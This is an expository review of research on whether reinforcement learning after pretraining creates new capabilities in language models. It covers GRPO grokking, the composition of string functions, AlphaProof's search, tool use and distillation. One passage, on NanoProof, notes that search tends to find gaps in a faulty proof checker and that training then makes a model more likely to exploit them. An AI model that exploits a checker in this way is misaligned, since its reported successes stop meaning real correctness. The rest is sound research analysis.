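GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then tried a dense reward, which gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. The model improved for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test.

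Training succeeded when Sun and colleagues used the two rewards in sequence, starting with partial credit and then switching to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved every test puzzle. They call this jump grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after long training with little visible progress.

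The warm-up probably mattered because successes would otherwise have been too rare to learn from. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. If one program in ten million passes, the average wait for a success is about 13,000 updates. If partial credit raises that rate to only one in 10,000, a success appears about every 13 updates, which is often enough for training to build on.

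The warm-up didn't always help. On PREPEND, a harder family, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Training on easier puzzles first was an alternative, but its success depended on which puzzles were used. A curriculum that included matching tape patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, while one that included reading the colours as binary numbers did not, although the two sets were about equally difficult.

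At a threshold of 0.1%, this clearly counts as creation relative to the starting model for most of the HAS puzzles. As with other programming tasks, lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the result. It also fits Li and Liu's account of barriers, since partial credit gives feedback on progress, while pass-or-fail RL alone did not cross the barrier.

It is less certain how much the model discovered. Sun and colleagues note that the game resembles building finite automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. Finding a sequence with a finite automaton is a textbook exercise in computer science, so the model may have already known the method and lacked only the ability to carry it out in an unfamiliar language.

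### Composing known skills

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity or a moving box. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems for several combinations of complications it had not seen, compared with almost none before. It still failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion periodic.

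*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study with the same first author, found much weaker results in mathematics. RL on separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models failed in almost all cases on problems that needed two skills together. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge pieces of code without inventing new reasoning steps.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation: the mathematical training gave models no reason to combine anything. They tested this with 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or reversing the characters. Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16.

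In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the function definitions and worked out the results of single functions. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 examples, so it had to memorise what each function's name meant. In the second stage, they trained the model on only some of the functions, using RL with a pass-or-fail reward, and tested it on combinations of the others.

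RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on nested pairs stayed below 25%. RL on pairs raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy on deeper nesting that the model had never practised, to 27% for three functions and about 15% for four.

Better accuracy on individual functions can't explain this result. A model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time would solve 81% of pairs if it applied one after the other. Most failures of the model trained on single functions came from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. After RL on pairs, the model no longer ignored functions, and its most common mistake was applying a single function incorrectly.

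The trained model's advantage also grew with repeated sampling. On problems with five nested functions, it led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points, or about 64 of the 256 test problems, with 1,024 attempts. The answers are strings, which are hard to guess.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After RL on nested string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it solved 35%. A model with the string training but without the Countdown basics failed completely.

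To compare RL with supervised training, the researchers repeatedly sampled answers to the two-function problems, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model scored only 15% on two-function problems and never more than 2.6% on three-function problems. This counts against Li and Liu's view that creation depends on the supply of candidate answers rather than on the training objective, because RL and fine-tuning both used the model's own answers and the same kind of check. Li and Liu could reply that RL had better candidate answers, since it draws new samples after every small update. RL also makes failed answers less likely, which may have broken the model's habit of ignoring a function.

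The model's habit of looking for only one function is also a weakness of the experiment, because the model may have learned it from fine-tuning on more than 100,000 answers to single-function problems. If the original Llama can work through nested functions when it sees their definitions, RL may have restored a skill that the fine-tuning suppressed.

### Does RL start composition or extend it?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that RL needs some examples of composition to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five produced large gains if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but no gains if it had included only separate problems. The paper acknowledges that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

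*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about writing programs, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. A handful of SFT examples that the model couldn't solve by a shortcut were enough to teach composition, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts failed to teach it. RL maintained the skill but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

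The results of *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues may differ because their models had different prior training. Nested function calls are common in computer code, so Llama 3.1's pretraining data probably included many of them, even though the functions themselves were new. If so, every successful run started from a model with some exposure to composition, and the studies differ only in where that exposure came from. This would match Zhang and colleagues' finding that 1% of pretraining data can be enough for RL to build on.

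The content of the RL problems also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while RL on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), removing 8 skills, a third of the total, from the RL problems lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered substantially when the researchers restored problems that combined the missing skills with others.

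*Composition-RL* (2026) tried this on larger models by joining pairs of ordinary problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy over eight attempts on tests that chained three problems together, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. Models trained with ordinary RL already solved these chains much of the time, so the gains are evidence of greater reliability rather than capability creation.

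*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@32 on the hard part of OlymMATH, a contest mathematics benchmark, rose from 16% to 36%. SFT on puzzles contributed 7 percentage points, ordinary RL another 6, and a bonus for unusual correct answers the last 7. RL therefore produced only part of the gain, and 32 attempts are too few to show that the solutions were new.

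### Is a new combination a new capability?

Suppose a model can compute f and g reliably but almost never computes f(g(x)) until RL teaches it to. One view is that the model gained a capability, because it now solves problems that it previously failed within the same budget. Almost every achievement combines familiar parts, as when a new proof uses known rules of inference or a new program uses known commands. If combinations never counted as new, creation would be nearly impossible by definition, just as it is when support includes every possible string. Yuan and colleagues add that cognitive science treats composed skills in humans as new skills.

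The opposing view is that the base model already had the relevant capabilities, and RL taught it to do in one response what a user could already get from two. A short script could ask the base model for g(x), then use a second prompt to ask for f of the result. If each call succeeds 90% of the time, the script solves 81% of the problems without any training.

Both views can be correct about the same model, since accessible support depends on how the model generates its answers. The combination was within accessible support only when the model was called by a script, not when it gave a single response. The script works only because the question states which function to apply first. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* points out that writing a proof requires choosing relevant lemmas and putting them in a valid order. A script that contained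 those choices would contain much of the solution. The claim that a combination is new is therefore much stronger when finding it is the hard part of the problem.

Countdown is a simple example because the player has to find the right combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as trees with unfamiliar shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and certain lopsided shapes remained difficult even at the same depth, so the length of a solution alone doesn't determine whether a model can find it.

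### Why frontier results can't settle the question

The strongest models now solve problems far harder than any in these experiments. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Such a score alone does not prove that post-training creates capabilities.

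But the score measures only the finished system. To credit post-training, a researcher would have to sample the model from just before that stage on the same problems, with the same tools and token limits. Astra's base model isn't public, and an earlier OpenAI model is a poor substitute because it may also differ in size and pretraining. Even if the base model failed, outsiders couldn't tell whether RL, SFT or some other stage made the difference.

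The pretraining data is also secret. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which reasoning skills a model already has without knowing what it was trained on. A solution that looks original may follow a method from an obscure paper in the training data. The secrecy also prevents sceptics from showing that Astra's base model could have found the solutions with enough attempts.

OpenAI could run much of the test itself. Sampling each problem 3,000 times is enough to reliably detect a success rate of 0.1%. The current version of the tier has 43 problems, so this would take 129,000 responses.

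## Search and tools: changing how answers are generated

In ordinary sampling, a model gets no help until it has finished its answer. Developers can instead intervene during generation by checking each step, returning to an earlier point after a mistake, or running code that the model writes. These methods can make a nearly impossible problem easy without changing the model, so researchers have to separate their effects from those of training.

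### The cost of crossing a barrier

In the earlier 20-step task, where the model gets each step right half the time, it needs about a million complete attempts on average to reach a solution. If a checker lets it keep its correct steps, it needs only about 40 step attempts. For n steps with a success rate of p each, the averages are 1/p^n complete attempts and n/p step attempts, so the first grows exponentially with the length of the task and the second grows linearly.

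Most of the saving comes from keeping correct steps rather than from catching mistakes early. If the checker stops each attempt at its first error but the model must start over, a solution still takes about 2.1 million step attempts on average.

Occasional checks help too. With a check after every five steps, a block of five succeeds on average once in 32 tries, so four blocks take about 128 tries, or 640 steps. An unreliable checker is also useful. If it passes one in ten bad steps, about 15% of the solutions it approves are entirely correct, so a final check would find a correct one among about seven.

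These figures apply when the checker can detect whether a step leads to the solution. Many real checkers detect only whether a step is legal. If each step of a 20-step proof has two legal moves and only one leads to the proof, checking legality rules out neither, and an unguided search again has about a million paths to try.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents a system that proves theorems in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs step by step. In one run, 18% of the otherwise valid steps led to a goal equivalent to one already on the same path. Lean accepted these steps even though they made no progress. A search program therefore needs a way to estimate progress as well as a proof checker.

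Process rewards use the same kind of check during training. In the 20-step task, rewarding only complete solutions reinforces one attempt in a million, while rewarding each correct step reinforces some part of at least half of all attempts. The model still writes each answer in a single pass, but its steps become more reliable.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) tested this on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate mathematics problems. GRPO with a reward only for complete proofs raised pass@64 by 1.2 percentage points, and a version with feedback on individual steps raised it by 2.5. The difference is about three of the 244 test problems, which is weak evidence, although the paper also reports gains on another benchmark.

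### AlphaProof: training on what search finds

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines search with training. It builds a Lean proof one tactic at a time. A tactic is a short command that changes the current goal, for example by applying a known theorem or splitting the goal into parts. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals and assumptions, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Lean runs each proposed tactic, and the search program discards those that fail.

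The valid tactics form a tree of partial proofs, which the program extends one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the theorem and repeatedly follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) π(a | s)^(1/τ) √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1),

until it reaches a proof state that the program has not yet expanded. Here s is the current state, Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and π is the network's probability for the tactic. N(s) counts how often the search has tried any tactic from this state, and N(s, a) counts how often it has tried this one. Q favours branches that seem close to a proof, while the rest of the formula favours likely tactics that the search has seldom tried. The factor c(s) sets the balance between the two, and τ controls how closely the search follows the network's probabilities.

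Because the tree keeps every partial proof, the program can reuse the earlier steps when a branch fails. When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, the program can also work on each separately. Splitting the 20-step task into two independent halves would by itself reduce the average number of attempts from about a million at the whole task to about 2,000 at a half.

AlphaProof's network was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. A Gemini language model translated about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Only successful proofs became training data, and the network learned to predict their tactics with the same kind of loss as SFT. AlphaProof is an RL system, but it learns which tactics to propose by imitating the results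 of its own search.

Training on solutions found by search moves a gain from the search into the model's weights. In the 20-step task, a search of about 40 tries produces 20 correct steps to train on. If training on many such solutions raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 70%, about one in 1,250 complete attempts succeeds. Ordinary sampling can then find solutions without the checker, and developers can use search on harder tasks.

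The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, with only 300 simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. If training had only reduced the search needed to find the same proofs, the earlier versions should have caught up when given enough search. This is better evidence of capability creation than a comparison based on sampling alone, because every version had the same kind of search. But it covers only the amounts of search the researchers tried, and it compares overall scores instead of individual problems.

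NanoProof follows AlphaProof's method closely with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems within 16 attempts, each with up to 512 search iterations. Kripner and Straka found that the software connecting their system to Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, so they verify every proof separately. Such errors are especially harmful when developers train on search results, because a program that tries a huge number of steps is likely to find any gap in the checker, and training then makes the model more likely to exploit it.

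### Is search part of the budget?

Li and Liu count search as part of the budget that defines accessible support, but also as a way to cross barriers and so create capabilities. Whether later training elicits or creates the capability to solve the 20-step task therefore depends on the budget. The training only elicits it if the budget allows a search of several dozen checked steps, because the base model can already reach the solution that way, but creates it if the budget allows only 8,192 complete attempts, which are not enough to reach the solution.

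One way to remove this ambiguity is to define accessible support by ordinary sampling alone. Another is to give the models before and after training the same total compute and compare them with and without search. The table shows both approaches for the 20-step task, assuming training raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 90%. Each entry is the chance of finding a solution within 60 step attempts, which is enough for three complete attempts at the task.

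| Model | Complete attempts only | Search with checked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0003% | over 99% |
| After training | 32% | over 99.9% |

Training raised the success rate of a single attempt from about one in a million to 12%, so under ordinary sampling it created the capability. With search, however, the untrained model could already solve the task almost every time, and training only reduced the computation needed and made success slightly more reliable.

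Ordinary sampling is a simple standard that matches most pass@k studies and shows what a model can do without extra software. But it doesn't completely exclude search, because a reasoning model can detect a mistake in its own text and try another approach, and a longer token limit gives it more room to do so. Under this standard, a gain also counts as creation even when a short script could have obtained the same solutions from the base model.

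Matching compute tests whether a developer could have obtained the result from the base model with the same compute budget. That is closer to the practical question, but the budget is hard to define. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* notes that researchers measure tree search in expansions or calls to the verifier and whole-proof sampling in complete proofs, so the two budgets are not directly comparable.

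Training compute further complicates the comparison. AlphaProof's main RL phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is a Google processor for AI), or about 310 per problem across the 258 problems in the IMO benchmark. That is more than 600 times the longest search that Hubert and colleagues report. But the trained network can also be used on later problems, so the training compute per problem depends on how many problems people want solved. Pretraining raises the same issue. Kripner and Straka estimate that some stronger provers start from language models whose pretraining used about a thousand times as much compute as NanoProof's whole pipeline. They consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large language models at equal compute.

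AlphaProof can also train while working on a particular problem, a method its developers call test-time RL. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof then trains on those it can prove or disprove while continuing to attempt the original. The table compares this method with search alone.

| Method | Compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
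|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that test-time RL often finds solutions that more search alone would not. But test-time RL used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the longest search. If each tenfold increase in compute had kept adding as many percentage points as before, search would have solved about 52% and 56% of the IMO problems at the two larger budgets, and about 48% and 53% of the Putnam problems. These figures are close to test-time RL's results. Search may well level off instead, but showing that would require running it with as much compute as test-time RL.

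The best solution is to state in the claim how the answers were generated. A researcher who reports results only under ordinary sampling, or only with search, leaves out part of what training did.

### Tools and the random-oracle proof

In tool-integrated reasoning, a model writes a request to an external program, such as Python code to run, and reads the output before continuing. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives what it calls the first formal proof that this expands a language model's capabilities. The paper defines a model's thresholded support as the set of responses whose probability is at least ε. Its theorem states that, for some ε above zero and some family of problems, the thresholded support of a text-only model is a strict subset of that of the same model with a tool.

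The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that gives each input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose a problem asks for the oracle's output on x. The model with the tool can query the oracle and copy the result, but the text-only model can only guess, with a 2^−m chance of being right. For a response y* that contains the correct output,

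q(y*) = p(y*) × 2^−m.

With 256 bits, the text-only probability is smaller than the probability with the tool by a factor of about 10^77. We can therefore choose an ε between the two, so y* is in the thresholded support only when the model has the tool.

The proof must also show that adding the tool removes no responses from the model's support. Lin and Xu argue that the model can always choose not to call the tool, so every response with nonzero probability under q also has nonzero probability under p. This establishes inclusion for ordinary support, but not for the thresholded support in the theorem. Suppose the threshold ε is 0.1% and a text-only response has a probability of 0.15% without the tool. If the model calls the tool 90% of the time when it is available, the probability of that response could fall to 0.015%, below the threshold.

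The argument holds for the oracle problem if we count solved questions instead of individual responses. The text-only model answers correctly with a probability of about 2^−m, while the model with the tool succeeds when it queries the oracle and copies the output correctly. If the threshold for counting a question as solved lies between the two models' success rates, the tool adds the question to the solved set and removes none. On an ordinary benchmark, a model could still do worse on some questions because it calls a tool when it should not. A developer can avoid these losses by also sampling with the tool switched off, which at most doubles the number of samples.

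The random oracle represents missing information, because no amount of reasoning can reveal its output. The output of a real hash function such as SHA-256 looks random, but it comes from a fixed calculation that a text-only model could in principle carry out step by step. The difficulty is doing so accurately within a limited number of tokens.

### What fits in a token budget

Lin and Xu prove another theorem about that limit. They group responses that use the same algorithm into a strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if at least one response that uses it has nonzero probability and fits within B tokens, including the prompt and the tool's input and output. They prove that, for any budget, the model with the tool has strictly more feasible strategies than the text-only model once the problem is large enough.

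The proof compares how solution length grows. A Python loop that tests every number up to N takes a few dozen tokens, almost regardless of N, while a text-only model must write out each test. At ten tokens per number, a 16,384-token response can cover about 1,600 numbers, whereas the loop can cover ten million. The inclusion step works here because the definition requires only nonzero probability.

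That requirement also makes the theorem weak as a claim about models, because a strategy counts as feasible if the interface allows it, even if the model is unlikely to write it. As with ordinary support, even an untrained network with a Python interpreter has almost every short algorithm among its feasible strategies.

A model with more feasible strategies doesn't necessarily solve more problems. A text-only model can't add the numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time, but it can use the formula N(N + 1)/2, which counts as a different strategy. The budget also excludes running time, so a short program that would run for a million years still counts as feasible.

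The input must also fit in the budget. One of the paper's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which generally has a million coefficients. Putting them in the prompt would exceed most budgets with or without a tool, although a program could load them from a file. The theorem is most convincing for problems that are short to describe but need a long calculation with no known shortcut.

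### The Qwen3-8B experiment

To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on 10,000 math problems and let it run Python code. They compared it with a text-only model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, and 512 of the hardest Omni-MATH problems whose answers a program could check reliably.

| Benchmark | Text only, pass@1 | With Python, pass@1 | Text only, pass@256 | With Python, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
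| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

With 256 attempts per Omni-MATH problem, the model with Python solved about 79 problems that the text-only model missed (15.4% of the set) and missed about 9 that the text-only model solved (1.8%). The 79 are nearly half of the 162 problems the text-only model missed. In Wu and colleagues' test of text-only RL, also with 256 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 17% of the Olympiad problems it had missed before RL. The two tests used different models and problems, but the gap is large.

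The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tool. The text-only results appear to come from the original Qwen3-8B, without Python or the additional RL. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model with RL, but they used it to compare accuracy during training, not in the test with 256 attempts. Text-only RL usually adds little at that many attempts, so the tool probably contributed most of the gain. Giving 256 attempts each to the text-only RL model and to the original model with Python would separate the effects of the tool and the training.

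The same issue affects the paper's claim that Python is more than a calculator. A Gemini model rated how easily a standard algorithm could solve each problem. Even on the problems rated least algorithmic, the model with Python led by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts. That could mean that code helps with abstract reasoning, or that RL improved the model's reasoning in text.

In one example from the paper, the model combined mathematical insight with code. The task was to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 that allow a certain polygon to fit inside a circle. The model used mathematical insight to reduce the geometry to an equation, then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs. Testing them in text would have taken far more than the 16,384 tokens available.

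How often a model uses a tool is a poor measure of how much the tool helps. In another version of the training, Lin and Xu encouraged the model to run code earlier. The average number of code runs per AIME 2025 problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, without a statistically detectable change in accuracy.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* isolates the effect of training more directly by comparing agents that all have access to tools. It varies both the number of samples, k, and the number of rounds of interaction, T, which are not interchangeable. For example, if a question requires looking up a film's director and then the director's birthplace, an agent limited to one lookup may fail however many samples it draws.

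The RL-trained agent's lead over the base agent grew with the number of samples, whereas Yue and colleagues found the opposite for mathematics without tools. SFT on matched data reduced what the agent could solve on the same tasks. These results suggest that RL can expand what a model does with a tool, beyond the benefit of having the tool.

### Does the capability belong to the model or the system?

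A system can solve problems that none of its parts could solve alone. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Human experts had translated the problems into Lean. For problems that asked for a value or set as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof disproved at least 98% of the wrong candidates on two of the solved problems, but only 7% on the hardest. It then needed two to three days of test-time RL for each problem it solved. Because the result came from the whole system, the network's contribution can't be inferred from it alone.

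Someone who will always use the whole system has little reason to measure the model and its tools separately. A researcher who wants to know what training added should keep the tools the same before and after training. Finding out how much of the capability is in the model's weights requires testing the model without tools.

What the model can still do without the tool depends on what the tool supplied. If it supplied information, as the random oracle does, the success rate falls to chance, and the model retains only the tendency to query it. If it supplied computation, some of the capability can survive. Without Python, the model in the polygon example could still find the equation but could not test all the pairs. The experiments with Qwen3-8B did not test the trained model without Python, so they do not show how much of its improvement depended on the tool.

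Search can have a more lasting effect on the model, because developers can train it on the solutions that search finds. The final version of AlphaProof needed far fewer simulations than earlier versions to reach the same score, which means much of the gain was in its weights. But it still used search, and its results don't show how many theorems the network could prove in a single attempt without backtracking.

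A model can also retain information from a tool if developers train it on the tool's output. The tool then supplies demonstrations, much as a stronger model does in distillation.

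## Demonstrations and hints from a stronger source

A model that learns only from its own attempts cannot reinforce a solution it has not sampled. Demonstrations avoid this limit, so a stronger model can in principle teach a weaker one something new. Several experiments suggest that distillation does this in practice, but few rule out the possibility that the weaker model could already solve the same problems with enough attempts.

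### Whose answers the model learns from

Suppose a solution depends on an idea that the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying. Ten thousand samples have about a 1% chance of including it, so fine-tuning the model on its own accepted answers will almost certainly provide no example of the idea. A stronger model that uses the idea routinely can supply hundreds of examples. If training on these raises the base model's chance of trying the idea to 10%, solutions that depend on it become 100,000 times as likely and enter accessible support for almost any practical number of samples.

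Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR in 2022, a method that relies mainly on the model's own answers. The model writes out reasoning for each question, and the developer keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer, fine-tunes the model on it and repeats the process. One round resembles reweighting, because it trains the model toward its own distribution restricted to accepted answers, so it doesn't add methods that the model never sampled. Several rounds can go further, because the improved model generates the next round's answers and may complete chains of steps that it used to get wrong.

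STaR also has a step that does more than reweight the model's own samples, because the answer key supplies information those samples lacked. When the model fails a question, the developer shows it the correct answer, asks for reasoning that leads to that answer, and then trains the model on the reasoning as if it had never seen the answer.

### A distilled model across the pass@k curve

Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models fall behind their base models when both get many attempts. They ran the same test on a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation gives the student new reasoning patterns from the teacher and takes it beyond the base model's limits.

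The absence of a crossing is good evidence that distillation does something that short RL runs do not. But a model that writes much longer answers uses more tokens for the same number of attempts. On mathematics benchmarks, Wu and colleagues measured an average of 1,426 tokens per response for Qwen2.5-32B and 10,422 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Those models differ in size, but if the ratio were similar for the 7-billion-parameter pair, the base model could make about seven attempts with the tokens the distilled model uses for one. Giving both models the same number of tokens would therefore narrow the gap, though it might not close it.

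### SFT and RL on the same problems

Wu and colleagues compared the DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B described earlier with SFT of the same base model on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K. The table gives pass@256 for the base, DAPO and SFT models, and the number of problems that SFT gained and lost relative to the base model.

| Benchmark | Base | SFT | DAPO | Gained by SFT | Lost by SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
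| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 4 | 4 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 5 | 1 |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 15 | 2 |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% | 28 | 18 |
| Olympiad | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% | 49 | 25 |

Unlike DAPO, SFT never reduced coverage. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% versus 36.0% for SFT), but the SFT model matched it at 16 attempts and scored higher with more.

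Whether this supports the conclusion that imitation preserves and extends a model's abilities while RL narrows them depends on who wrote the solutions. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides a final answer and three solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 for each of its roughly 103,000 problems. The dataset has no other worked solutions, so the SFT run was almost certainly distillation from a much stronger model. DAPO used only the final answers.

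The two runs therefore differed in their training data as well as their training method. The SFT run used up to 300,000 worked solutions from R1, while the RL run used the model's own attempts and a check on the result. The experiment shows that the same starting model can solve more problems when it learns from a stronger model's solutions to similar ones, but not that the SFT objective protects coverage better than RL does. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own accepted answers to nested string problems, it did much worse than a model trained with RL.

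Even the DAPO run had some help from R1, because He et al. kept only problems for which several R1 solutions agreed on the answer. Building the dataset took $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and 127,000 GPU hours. Before cleaning, the source material contained 90% of the AIME 2024 problems and about a third of the Olympiad problems. A leaked problem would have given the SFT model a complete solution to copy, and the copying would have looked exactly like capability creation. The researchers searched for similar questions and had a language model judge whether each pair matched, which should have removed most of the overlap.

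The Minerva result shows the largest gap between SFT and DAPO, but it is weak evidence that SFT beat the base model. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur almost one time in five. The SFT model also solved 7 more problems when its attempts rose from 16 to 32, 26 more from 32 to 64, and only 5 more from 64 to 128. Independent samples under fixed settings are very unlikely to produce a jump like the one from 32 to 64, which is larger than SFT's whole lead over the base model.

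The Olympiad result is firmer. A split as uneven as 49 to 25 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 49 gained problems are a third of those the base model missed, and about twice as many as DAPO gained.

### Guide: hints after every attempt fails

A teacher can also give a hint and let the student write the solution. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, built this into a training method called Guide. It targets problems on which every attempt fails, which give GRPO no reward signal. For each problem, training proceeds as follows:

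1. The model makes k attempts from the ordinary prompt.
2. If all of them fail, it makes k more with a hint added to the prompt.
3. The verifier scores every attempt, and GRPO treats those with and without the hint as one group.
4. The update makes successful answers more likely given the ordinary prompt, so that the model learns to do without the hint.

The last step needs a correction because the model wrote the hinted answers with the hint in its prompt but is learning to answer without it. Guide multiplies each token's update by an importance weight, which is the token's current probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint when the model sampled it. If a token had a 50% chance with the hint and has a 5% chance without it, the weight is 0.1.

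The correction keeps training aimed at performance without hints, but it gives the least weight to the tokens that depended most on the hint. Guide adjusts the weights further, which may soften this effect. STaR has no such weights, so its SFT gives full weight to answers the model could write only with help.

Nath and colleagues prove that Guide improves faster than ordinary GRPO if hinted answers earn above-average rewards in their groups. To a first approximation, the extra improvement on a problem is proportional to

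p (1 − p)^k,

where p is the success rate without a hint, assuming hinted answers have the same average advantage on every problem. This expression is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). With 16 attempts, that is a success rate of about 5.9%. At a success rate of one in a million, the extra improvement is about 22,000 times smaller, and at zero it vanishes. The researchers themselves list a nonzero p among the conditions for a large benefit. The theorem covers only a single small update, and success rates can grow over many updates, but what it describes is faster learning of tail behaviours, which is elicitation.

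In the experiments, GPT-4o turned human-written solutions into hints that gave a general direction without revealing the solution path. The training set had 93,700 mathematics problems. On a random 10,000 of them, adding hints to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k before any training. Training with Guide led to MATH500 scores of 82.7% with one attempt and 93.6% with 16, compared with 80.8% and 92.6% for a version of GRPO that discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail. Guide improved the average across mathematics benchmarks by up to 4%.

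A lead of one percentage point at 16 attempts amounts to five problems, and 16 attempts are too few to test for creation. The same limit affects the paper's study of ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nath and colleagues counted a "capability gain" when the starting model failed a problem in all 16 attempts and the trained model solved it in one. At every size, most progress came from problems that the starting model had solved within 16 attempts. Even the remaining gains probably include some elicitation, because 16 attempts are so few.

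A hint can supply information that the model is missing. If it names an idea that the model would try once in a million attempts, it provides about 20 bits, and the model works out the rest of the solution. The solution was already accessible with the hint in the prompt, but training that makes the model think of the idea without the hint has created a capability.

### Teacher help at the edge of reach

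*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) gives the teacher a smaller role. Each round of training has three stages.

The researchers first test which problems the model can solve with repeated sampling. They sample up to 256 answers per problem in each of three runs and record when the first correct one appears. A problem is "Frontier" if the first correct answer takes between 33 and 256 samples on average, and "Beyond" if the model doesn't solve it within 256.

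A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 to 43 of the Frontier and Beyond problems nearest the cut-offs, and the student is fine-tuned on these solutions. The teacher is instructed to include a check halfway through, consider an alternative approach, and give the final answer in a standard format.

Finally, the student trains with GRPO on problems of varying difficulty. These have to include enough problems that the student sometimes solves, because otherwise most groups would contain no success. The mix shifts towards harder problems as the student improves. The researchers then measure the student's reach again and start the next round, for three rounds in all.

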